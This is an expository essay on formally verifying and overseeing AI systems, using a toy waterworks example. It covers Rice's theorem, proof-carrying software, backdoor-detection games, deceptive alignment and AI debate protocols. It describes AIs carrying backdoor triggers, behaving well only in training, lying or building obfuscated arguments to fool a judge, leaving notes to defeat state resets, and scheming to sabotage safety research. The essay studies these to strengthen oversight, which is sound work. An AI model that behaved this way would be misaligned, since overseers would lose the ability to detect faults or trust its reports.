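An overseer with the key to an encrypted computation can read the program inside it but may still be unable to tell what the program will do. The same problem arises whenever a plan hands a task to software or another AI. Suppose the waterworks wants to replace its written valve rules with a control program that decides hour by hour which valves to open. The engineer has the program's full text, but the plan's safety depends on how the program will respond to readings nobody has seen yet.

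### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. His theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a checker could decide for every controller whether it ever contaminates the water. Given any program M, the engineer could write a controller that keeps all the valves shut while it runs M and opens a river valve into the supply if M finishes. This controller contaminates the water if and only if M halts, so the engineer could use the checker to decide whether any program halts. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist. The proof can be adapted to a different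 property by changing what the controller does after M finishes.

Many questions about programs remain decidable. Anyone can check whether a program's text mentions valve B, or run the program to see what it does in its first million steps. A real controller also has finite memory, so in principle an algorithm could check everything the controller might do. But a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, and for programs with limited memory the general question is PSPACE-complete.

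### The verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying that AI systems are aligned can have all of these properties:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Generality*: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
- *Tractability*: it runs in polynomial time.

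Giving up any one of them makes some kind of assurance possible.

| Property given up | What an overseer can still do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Search all cases with a solver such as Reluplex or Marabou | Takes exponential time in the worst case, so it suits moderate-sized networks and simple properties |
| Generality | Prove that the system behaves well on a limited range of inputs | Leaves other inputs uncovered and may fail to certify good systems |
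| Soundness | Test random inputs, or score the system with a model trained on human ratings | Sometimes approves a bad system |

Like the random valve settings, random inputs can expose common failures but not those that are very rare. They also show little about how the program behaves on inputs from any other source.

Agarwal gives a separate argument for each property. The first argument is that checking behaviour on all inputs takes too much computation. For a simple type of neural network, deciding whether any input breaks even a basic limit on the output is NP-complete. For language models that can write out unlimited intermediate reasoning, Rice's theorem shows that the question is undecidable.

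The second argument is that behaviour does not reveal a system's goals. Ten units in one layer of a network can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output. Agarwal assumes that two systems with identical outputs can still differ in alignment because of what happens inside them. The third argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and a bad system might differ from a good one only on inputs the procedure did not test.

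The last two arguments have serious gaps. The theorem requires that alignment depend only on a system's outputs, and also that it can differ between systems whose outputs always match. No definition of alignment satisfies both conditions. Part of the evidence for the second condition comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an AI learned to run to the end of each level because the coin was always there. During training, that AI acts like one that seeks the coin, but the two act differently once someone moves the coin, so their outputs do not always match. The third argument doesn't account for procedures that read a program as well as run it. For example, a proof based on a sorting program's code can show that the program works on infinitely many lists.

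The first argument is enough to support the main conclusion. If P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure can be right about every network on every input. But an overseer may not need to certify every good system, especially if the maker can build one that is easy to certify.

### Writing the proof with the program

The standard reply to Rice's theorem is therefore that people can write a particular program together with a proof about it. Suppose a small program called an interlock stands between the controller and the three valves of the toy waterworks. It moves one valve at a time, starting with all three shut, and always allows commands to shut A or B. It obeys the other commands only under these conditions:

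- Open A only if C is shut.
- Open B only if C is open.
- Open C only if A is shut.
- Shut C only if B is shut.

The engineer wants to prove that A is shut whenever C is open, and that B is shut whenever C is shut. Together these rule out contamination. Both statements are true at the start, and none of the six commands can make either false, so they stay true after any sequence of commands. A statement that every step preserves is an *invariant*.

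The proof doesn't depend on the controller, so the controller could be an AI that nobody understands. With 300 valves, the engineer would check 600 commands instead of $2^{300}$ settings, if somebody could find a suitable invariant. But the proof assumes that the valves obey the interlock, and a corroded valve might not.

Proofs about larger programs used to take enormous effort. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. The proofs show that the kernel does what its specification describes and stops applications from changing or learning information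 without authorisation. These guarantees depend on a published list of assumptions.

AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. The checker is small enough for people to verify separately. An overseer can therefore accept a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

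### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

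Each of these tests runs a library on some inputs and checks for a failure. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

The property proved is that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proof covers only inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. One of the faults Claude found, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

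The guarantee still covers only programs that do one thing at a time, are compiled for RISC-V processors, and run in a mathematical model of Linux. It does not require the libraries to produce correct results, so an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it. A waterworks controller that never crashed could satisfy the same property while contaminating the town's water.

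No person could read all these proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Mathematicians have accepted a similar situation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

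A correct proof also doesn't guarantee anything about software outside its scope. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run.

### A specification for "does no harm"

An overseer who relies on a checked proof still has to read the statement it proves, because no proof checker can confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that for a full cryptographic protocol, reading the statement can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean, although that was much easier than checking the original arguments by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now choosing the specification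 and the model of the system, since proofs have become easy to produce.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that bugs are easier to find when the rule a program should follow is known. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found all 21 when researchers told it which rule the code violated, but only eight when it had to infer the rule. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of an ordinary specification, because by naming the violated rule, the researchers also told the model where to look. A real specification might contain hundreds of rules, and nobody would know in advance which one the program breaks.

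Nobody has a specification for "does no harm" comparable to the one for "does not crash". A model of the processor and operating system is enough to define a crash, because a crash happens inside the computer. A specification for "does no harm" would have to describe how the program's outputs affect people, including effects that the specification's writers had not thought of. Metz makes a similar point in *Cyber Defence* about ordinary software, whose designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

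The do-no-harm principle for action plans has an exact definition, but it assumes a model that already lists every bad fact and every effect of each action. Writing that list for a town would take most of the effort, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. An engineer can still prove narrower statements, such as the one about the interlock, and judge the remaining risks by other means.

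### The cost of agreeing on values

People could talk to an AI until it shared their judgment of what is good, instead of writing everything down. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages this would take. The model has $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, some human and some AI. Each task has at most $D$ possible states, and a function gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual, and each message lets the others rule out some states. They agree on a task when their estimates of its value differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

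Nayebi proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can agree on every task after a number of messages of at most the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

For one person, one AI and one task, this reduces to the order of $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. An earlier result of Aaronson's shows that if the two started from the same beliefs, about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages would be enough, however many states there were. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. Without shared starting beliefs, the guarantee also includes $D$, which is $2^{300}$ for the waterworks with 300 valves.

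Those figures are upper bounds, which describe what is sufficient. Nayebi's lower bound shows that no way of exchanging messages can avoid the growth with the number of tasks and agents. If there are exponentially many of either, agreement takes exponentially long. Intuitively, the values in one task may be unrelated to those in another, so settling one may not help with the next. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns as the numbers of tasks, agents and states grow.

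These are worst-case results, and actual values have more structure than the model requires. People who want clean water in one town will want it in the next, so an AI does not have to ask again. The results are a good reason to seek agreement on a few important matters instead of on everything. Even if the engineer and the AI agree, they could both be wrong, for example in believing that a polluted river is clean.

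### Programs that nobody wrote

Most current AI systems are trained neural networks, so no programmer could have written a proof alongside the code. An overseer can at least confirm which network is running. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves cryptographically that a particular language model produced a particular reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), checking the proof takes about 17 seconds, although producing it takes around 72 times as much computing per processor as running the model. Such proofs would stop a supplier from passing a safety assessment with one model and then running another, but they don't show that the model is harmless.

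A *backdoor* is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has to decide, as each input arrives, whether it is a trigger. This is a more modest goal than certifying the whole model, but it would be enough for an engineer who can block a single command.

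They define the problem as a game about models that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks an original model $f$ from a known class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks an altered model $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

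The defender sees a complete description of the model and can run it on random inputs. A class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The trigger must be drawn at random, because an attacker who knew it beforehand could make the original model behave abnormally on that input and the altered model behave normally, and the defender could not tell which was which.

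If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Controllers that open a valve whenever the water level is above some fixed mark have a VC dimension of 1, because no such controller opens the valve at a low level and shuts it at a higher one. If the class instead contains every possible function, the attacker can change any single answer without the defender being able to detect it. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

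The defender can win by training new models to imitate the suspect one. Suppose the altered model differs from the original on one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 random inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including any altered answers, so a model trained on the sample will usually predict the original's answer to the new input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect model's answer. With a VC dimension of 100 and enough repetitions, the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

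This strategy can take exponential time because the best general prediction method is slow. But if an efficient procedure can learn any model in the class from random examples, the defender can use it instead and win efficiently. The reverse does not always hold. Using an oracle that gives random answers, Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

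Sometimes the defender can do better by looking at how the model reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the path. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, each of them must take a long path through either the original tree or the altered one. Since the trigger is random, its path in the original is probably short, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

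No such shortcut works for every kind of program because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hidden behaviour can be undetectable to any efficient defender, even one who can read the whole program. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers of logic gates, a much more limited class.

Researchers have studied backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because a deceptive AI's bad behaviour need not depend on a randomly chosen trigger. Training new models to imitate the suspect one may also fail, since similar training might have produced the deception. A defence that examines the model's reasoning, as the one for decision trees does, might work better against deceptive alignment if it could detect the AI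 working out that it is no longer in training, but few such defences exist so far.

Knowing how a trained AI was made may help here too. In the cryptographic case, a defender who knew one secret from the program's construction could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the model was made, to find out when that makes detection feasible.

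## Debate between AIs before a human judge

An overseer who cannot verify an AI's work alone can ask a second AI to criticize it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game judged by a human. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most useful true information.

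In one example from "AI safety via debate", Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge would choose Bali because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of the lines of argument that bear on the choice.

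The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

### A game tree with eight leaves

The contest between the saboteur and the engineer at the toy waterworks works like a debate. The saboteur sets valves A and C, with the engineer setting B in between, and wins if this formula comes out true:

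(A or not C) and (B or C) and (not A or not C)

The question is whether the saboteur can always win. Alice answers yes and plays the saboteur, while Bob answers no and plays the engineer. Their game has three moves and eight possible endings, called the leaves of the game tree.

| Alice sets A | Bob sets B | Result if Alice opens C | Result if Alice shuts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | Bob wins | Alice wins |
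| open | shut | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| shut | open | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| shut | shut | Bob wins | Bob wins |

Suppose Alice opens A, Bob shuts B and Alice opens C. The judge checks only this leaf. The third condition fails, so Bob wins and the judge accepts "no", which is the right answer. This one leaf is good evidence because both debaters were trying to win, though it would prove nothing if they had moved at random. If Bob had carelessly opened B, Alice would have shut C, and the judge would have accepted the wrong answer.

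With 300 valves, the tree has $2^{300}$ leaves, but the judge still checks only one. Every question in PSPACE can take the form of such a game, with a polynomial number of moves and a final position that the judge can check in polynomial time. If both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can therefore correctly answer any question in PSPACE. Without help, the same judge could answer only questions in P, and with one AI supplying witnesses, only those in NP.

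Debate can also settle counting questions. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, which contains only two. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second figure. After two more rounds, Alice has to maintain that 15 is prime, which the judge can easily refute. A range up to $2^{300}$ would take 300 rounds, and so would counting the dangerous settings of 300 valves.

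In each round, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, which may be as hard as doing the count himself. Irving and colleagues do not expect trained systems to play perfectly on every problem in PSPACE, and they call the result an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which a program acted as judge and had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing the pixels. The debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

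### Human judgment as an oracle

The judge in the PSPACE result is a program. Theorists represent a human judge as an oracle that answers yes or no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that in training, the AI would predict a person's answers to the debaters' queries, while an actual person would answer the judge's, so only the judge's queries would take up human time.

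A result *relativises* if it stays true no matter which oracle everyone can consult. The link between debate and PSPACE relativises, because the judge only has to ask the oracle about ordinary final positions. A theorem Adi Shamir published in 1992 does not relativise. It shows that one untrusted prover with unlimited computing power, and no opponent, can convince an efficient verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, for example by replacing "A and B" with A × B, and then tests the result at values such as A = 17.

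This works for the waterworks formula, so an all-powerful AI could prove to the engineer that none of the $2^{300}$ settings is dangerous. But a person can't judge whether a plan is fair when valve A is "17 open". Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute concluded that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) quote this rule in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.

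The oracle is an idealized model of a human judge. Its answers are correct by definition and do not depend on earlier questions. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also allow answers that vary at random, since repeating a debate and taking the majority result reduces this noise. Repetition does not help with mistakes that most people make. If people tend to believe whatever an AI states confidently, the protocol will reliably find the answer they would give, which may be false.

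*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who makes mistakes while checking. In its protocol, a single AI defends a claim, and the person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Extra checks catch more false claims but also give the person more chances to reject a true one. Suppose any bad conference schedule breaks at least 5% of its requirements. Checking 59 requirements at random then catches a bad schedule about 95% of the time. But if the person mistakenly marks one in 50 satisfied requirements as broken, a perfect schedule passes all 59 checks only 30% of the time.

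### How little the judge has to read

After a debate about 300 valves, the judge still has to evaluate the formula at the final setting. Suppose the formula has 1,000 conditions with three valves each. The judge can avoid reading them all by asking the debater who says the formula is false to name one that fails. Ten bits are enough to identify one condition in 1,000, and three more bits give the positions of its valves. If the debater cannot name a failed condition, the formula is true.

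*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, called *cross-examination*, to any computation. Alice writes down the output of every logic gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

Alice can write out the judge's own final calculation in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge never has to read more than a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. This holds for every question that debate can decide efficiently, a class called PSPACE/poly (PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice prepared beforehand). The judge can't do much better, because a judge who reads $k$ bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, could end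 up reading at most $2^k$ different positions, depending on what those bits are. An answer that depends on all $n$ bits of the input therefore requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

The theorem limits only how much the judge reads. It assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and their transcript may be very long. A single bit can also take a long time to confirm if it represents a fact about the world, such as whether a valve still shuts.

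### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates with human debaters and human judges. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and exploited ambiguous words. The researchers countered this with stricter rules. One rule lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and does not know what has been said since. They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a large argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate.

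Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, supports each of those with ten more, and supports each of those with another ten. Her argument ends in 1,000 small steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows the claim is false but not where the error is. He must choose one of ten branches in each of three rounds, so he reaches the wrong step once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge sees a correct step and Alice wins.

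Now suppose Alice supports a true claim with 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge sees almost exactly the same debate. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the wrong step in the first argument.

Suppose, for example, that $N$ is a 617-digit number and the product of two secret primes. Alice says that $N$ is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Bob can show with a fast test that $N$ is composite, but he would have to factor it to say which of Alice's claims is false. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work, because a judge can learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

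Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater would keep adding subclaims that are probably true if the debater's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Honest arguments were also long, and a mistake in any one of their many steps could ruin them too. At some of the final steps, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

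Debate is therefore much less powerful when the debaters can do only limited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are efficient procedures, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may make random choices. But an expert can be justifiably confident about many things without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

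### Writing out every step

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks every step (all 1,000 in the example) and names one that is wrong. The person judges only that step.

This is called *doubly-efficient debate* because the honest debater and the judge both need only a feasible amount of computation. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of an AI that drafts contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person has to judge the same number of sentences however long the contract is.

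The drawback of debate is the length of the argument. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument has twelve levels, the debaters have to write and check a trillion steps. An AI might reach the answer through shortcuts it learned in training, while any argument that people could follow step by step would be too long to produce.

### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed which side has to locate the error. Their protocol, first published in 2025, goes as follows:

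1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small reward if her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The rules compare what these imply for the claim with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains points if the figure has moved in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it has moved the other way.
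5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the two of them repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the last level, a person judges one subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow each round so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate can make up for earlier losses.

In the 1,000-step example, Bob can say that the claim is false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is wrong, without knowing which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. When Alice picks one, he gives each of its ten parts 99%, and at the next level he gives each step 99.9%. Alice cannot find the error either. If she says that 99.9% is too low and picks a step at random, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so she gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument.

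But Bob can give the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are correct. An honest Alice then gains only 0.001 by exposing him, which is too little to train on. The protocol is useful only for arguments that meet a *stability* condition. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if its conclusion has probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

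For example, suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. The claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so to deny it, Bob has to doubt the supporting studies by at least about 26% on average. If all 66 are sound, Alice can pick the study Bob doubts most and gain at least about 0.26 when a person confirms it. The value of $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion needed all 99 studies to be right, $\rho$ would be 99, and Bob could deny it by doubting each study by about 1%.

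If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument with $d$ levels, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low and requires not too much more computation than hers. This second guarantee does not require stability, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid rewarding false ones.

The guarantee against lying has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on how much computation Bob needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and infeasibly large for 99. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so developers would have to retrain Bob several times for each change to Alice. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists,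 but ordinary training would have to find it. The 2025 version also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

The stability condition excludes many correct arguments. Every step of a mathematical proof has to be right, and a plan is safe only if it is safe in every case. Suppose Alice argues that the waterworks is safe with A open and safe with A shut, then splits each case by the position of B, and so on. Each split has a $\rho$ of only 2, but ten levels give $2^{10}$, the number of cases at the bottom, so the protocol saves nothing over checking every case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for computer-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

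### The cost of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and gives an answer for each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with it. A person judges the last subclaim.

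Bob does not need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice says that 66 out of 99 studies support the drug, but most do not, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it is misreported is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. The table shows what happens when an argument has three levels and every claim in it rests on 99 others in the same way.

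| What Alice reports at each level | Fewest false subclaims if she is lying | Lowest chance of catching her in one debate | Debates needed to catch her 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 1 in 59 | about 270 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 580,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 1 of 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

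This protocol handles the same kinds of argument as the prover-estimator version, but its guarantees are stronger. They apply to each individual question, and each side's best strategy is to play honestly, whatever the other does. That should make training more stable.

Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better without further assumptions. If a checker can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time, it needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions, even with an honest Bob helping. So if people could judge the safety of a valve setting only by considering that setting, and the argument split on one valve at a time, a debate would need around $2^{300}$ judgments. Progress would require knowing more about how human judgments relate to one another, or having Bob exploit limits on Alice's computing power. Changing the rules of debate would not help. Li and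 colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they think a weaker assumption might be enough.

### One AI that can be rewound

Debate assumes that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi question whether this is realistic and give protocols for a single untrusted AI. Guan and colleagues made the approach more efficient by using developers' ability to save an AI's state and restore it later.

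The method works for *robust* computations, whose results stay the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgments they rely on are changed. The AI first fixes a complete list of those judgments. The verifier then uses a standard proof technique to confirm that the claimed result follows from the list, without reading all of it, and compares randomly chosen entries with a person's answers. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries must be wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.31$, the chance that 77 random checks find no wrong entry is less than one in two trillion.

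The list may be too long to send, so the AI keeps it and answers questions about it. A dishonest AI could adapt its later answers to the earlier questions, so before each question the verifier restores the AI to its state when it finalized the list. The AI then has no memory of the other questions. This fails if the AI can leave notes for itself somewhere the verifier does not reset, which would be a concern for AI agents that can write files or use the internet.

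Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. A program that guesses a digit from six visible pixels stood in for the human judge. The computation ran this program on as many as 67 million sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, regardless of the size of the computation. For the largest computations, verification took about an eighth as long as repeating the computation. The AI's side of the protocol took about 60 times as long as the computation.

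The experiment shows that the method runs, but it was an easy case. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the vote was robust. They also point out that a verifier could have estimated a simple majority without the AI's help by sampling about as many sets of pixels. The protocol would be useful for computations that choose later questions based on earlier answers, but they did not test any. They assumed that saving and restoring the AI's state takes no resources. The method has the advantage of needing no cryptographic assumptions, which are coming under more scrutiny because of AI.

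### Experiments with judges

In the most recent of these experiments, which used no human judges, Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about its answers to difficult exam questions. Answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told a model to defend a wrong answer, the questioning model rejected most of the defences.

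Zhang and colleagues also review studies by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two debaters. In the 2023 study, many of the human judges' errors happened because advisers obscured the relevant evidence. A separate 2024 study they review found that AI explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

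These results support letting the judge hear from an opposing debater, but they do not show that people can reliably judge one small step of a huge argument. In 2020, Saunders and colleagues tested this more directly by showing each judge a single step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined result was unreliable. All the debate protocols described above depend on such verdicts, and their guarantees assume the verdicts are correct.

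### Properties that debate leaves out

Debate is most useful when one AI can find a fault and show it to the judge. A siren world, a wasteful division of goods and a dangerous valve setting can all have such faults. The maker of a plan has a reason to hide them, but an opponent who gains from winning has a reason to reveal them. Debate is therefore better than asking the maker for an explanation, as long as the opponent knows about the fault.

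It is harder to show that a plan has no fault. If a safe plan comes with an invariant, as the interlock did, a proof checker can confirm it without a debate. Other safe plans may be supported only by sensitive arguments, which fail if any one of a huge number of cases is wrong. The newer protocols require a judge to reject those plans along with the unsafe ones, while under the original rules the judge might accept both.

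Debate also cannot reveal what neither debater knows. An opponent without the key cannot tell whether an encrypted mind is suffering, and one that cannot distinguish tampering from normal operation cannot point it out. The judge also needs access to the facts. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin. Likewise, debating whether valves are corroded is useless unless someone inspects them. If people disagree about whether lower water pressure in one district is fair, the result of the debate will depend on who is judging.

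Even a stable argument can mislead a judge who sees only one piece of it. If all 66 studies of a drug relied on the same faulty measurements, a person who examined one of them might find nothing wrong. Such shared errors are a particular danger when AI agents produce the evidence.

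## Research and safety assessments written by AI agents

Errors that affect a whole body of evidence matter most when that evidence is used to argue that the next AI system is safe to deploy. AI agents already write code and run experiments for safety research, and one plan for aligning much more powerful systems is to let agents take over most of that research. People would then have to judge whether a system is safe by relying on research they did not do.

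In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system by mistake, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate.

### From one agent to the next

The plan starts with Agent 0. Its developers have confirmed that it is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 and human researchers then study its successor, Agent 1, and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the risk is low enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on, with people doing a smaller share of the work each time. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that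 assessing it remains feasible.

Some failures of the plan would be obvious, such as finding no way to align the next agent. Agent 0 might also be scheming and sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and consider an assessment that is honest and convincing but wrong.

### Tasks without an answer key

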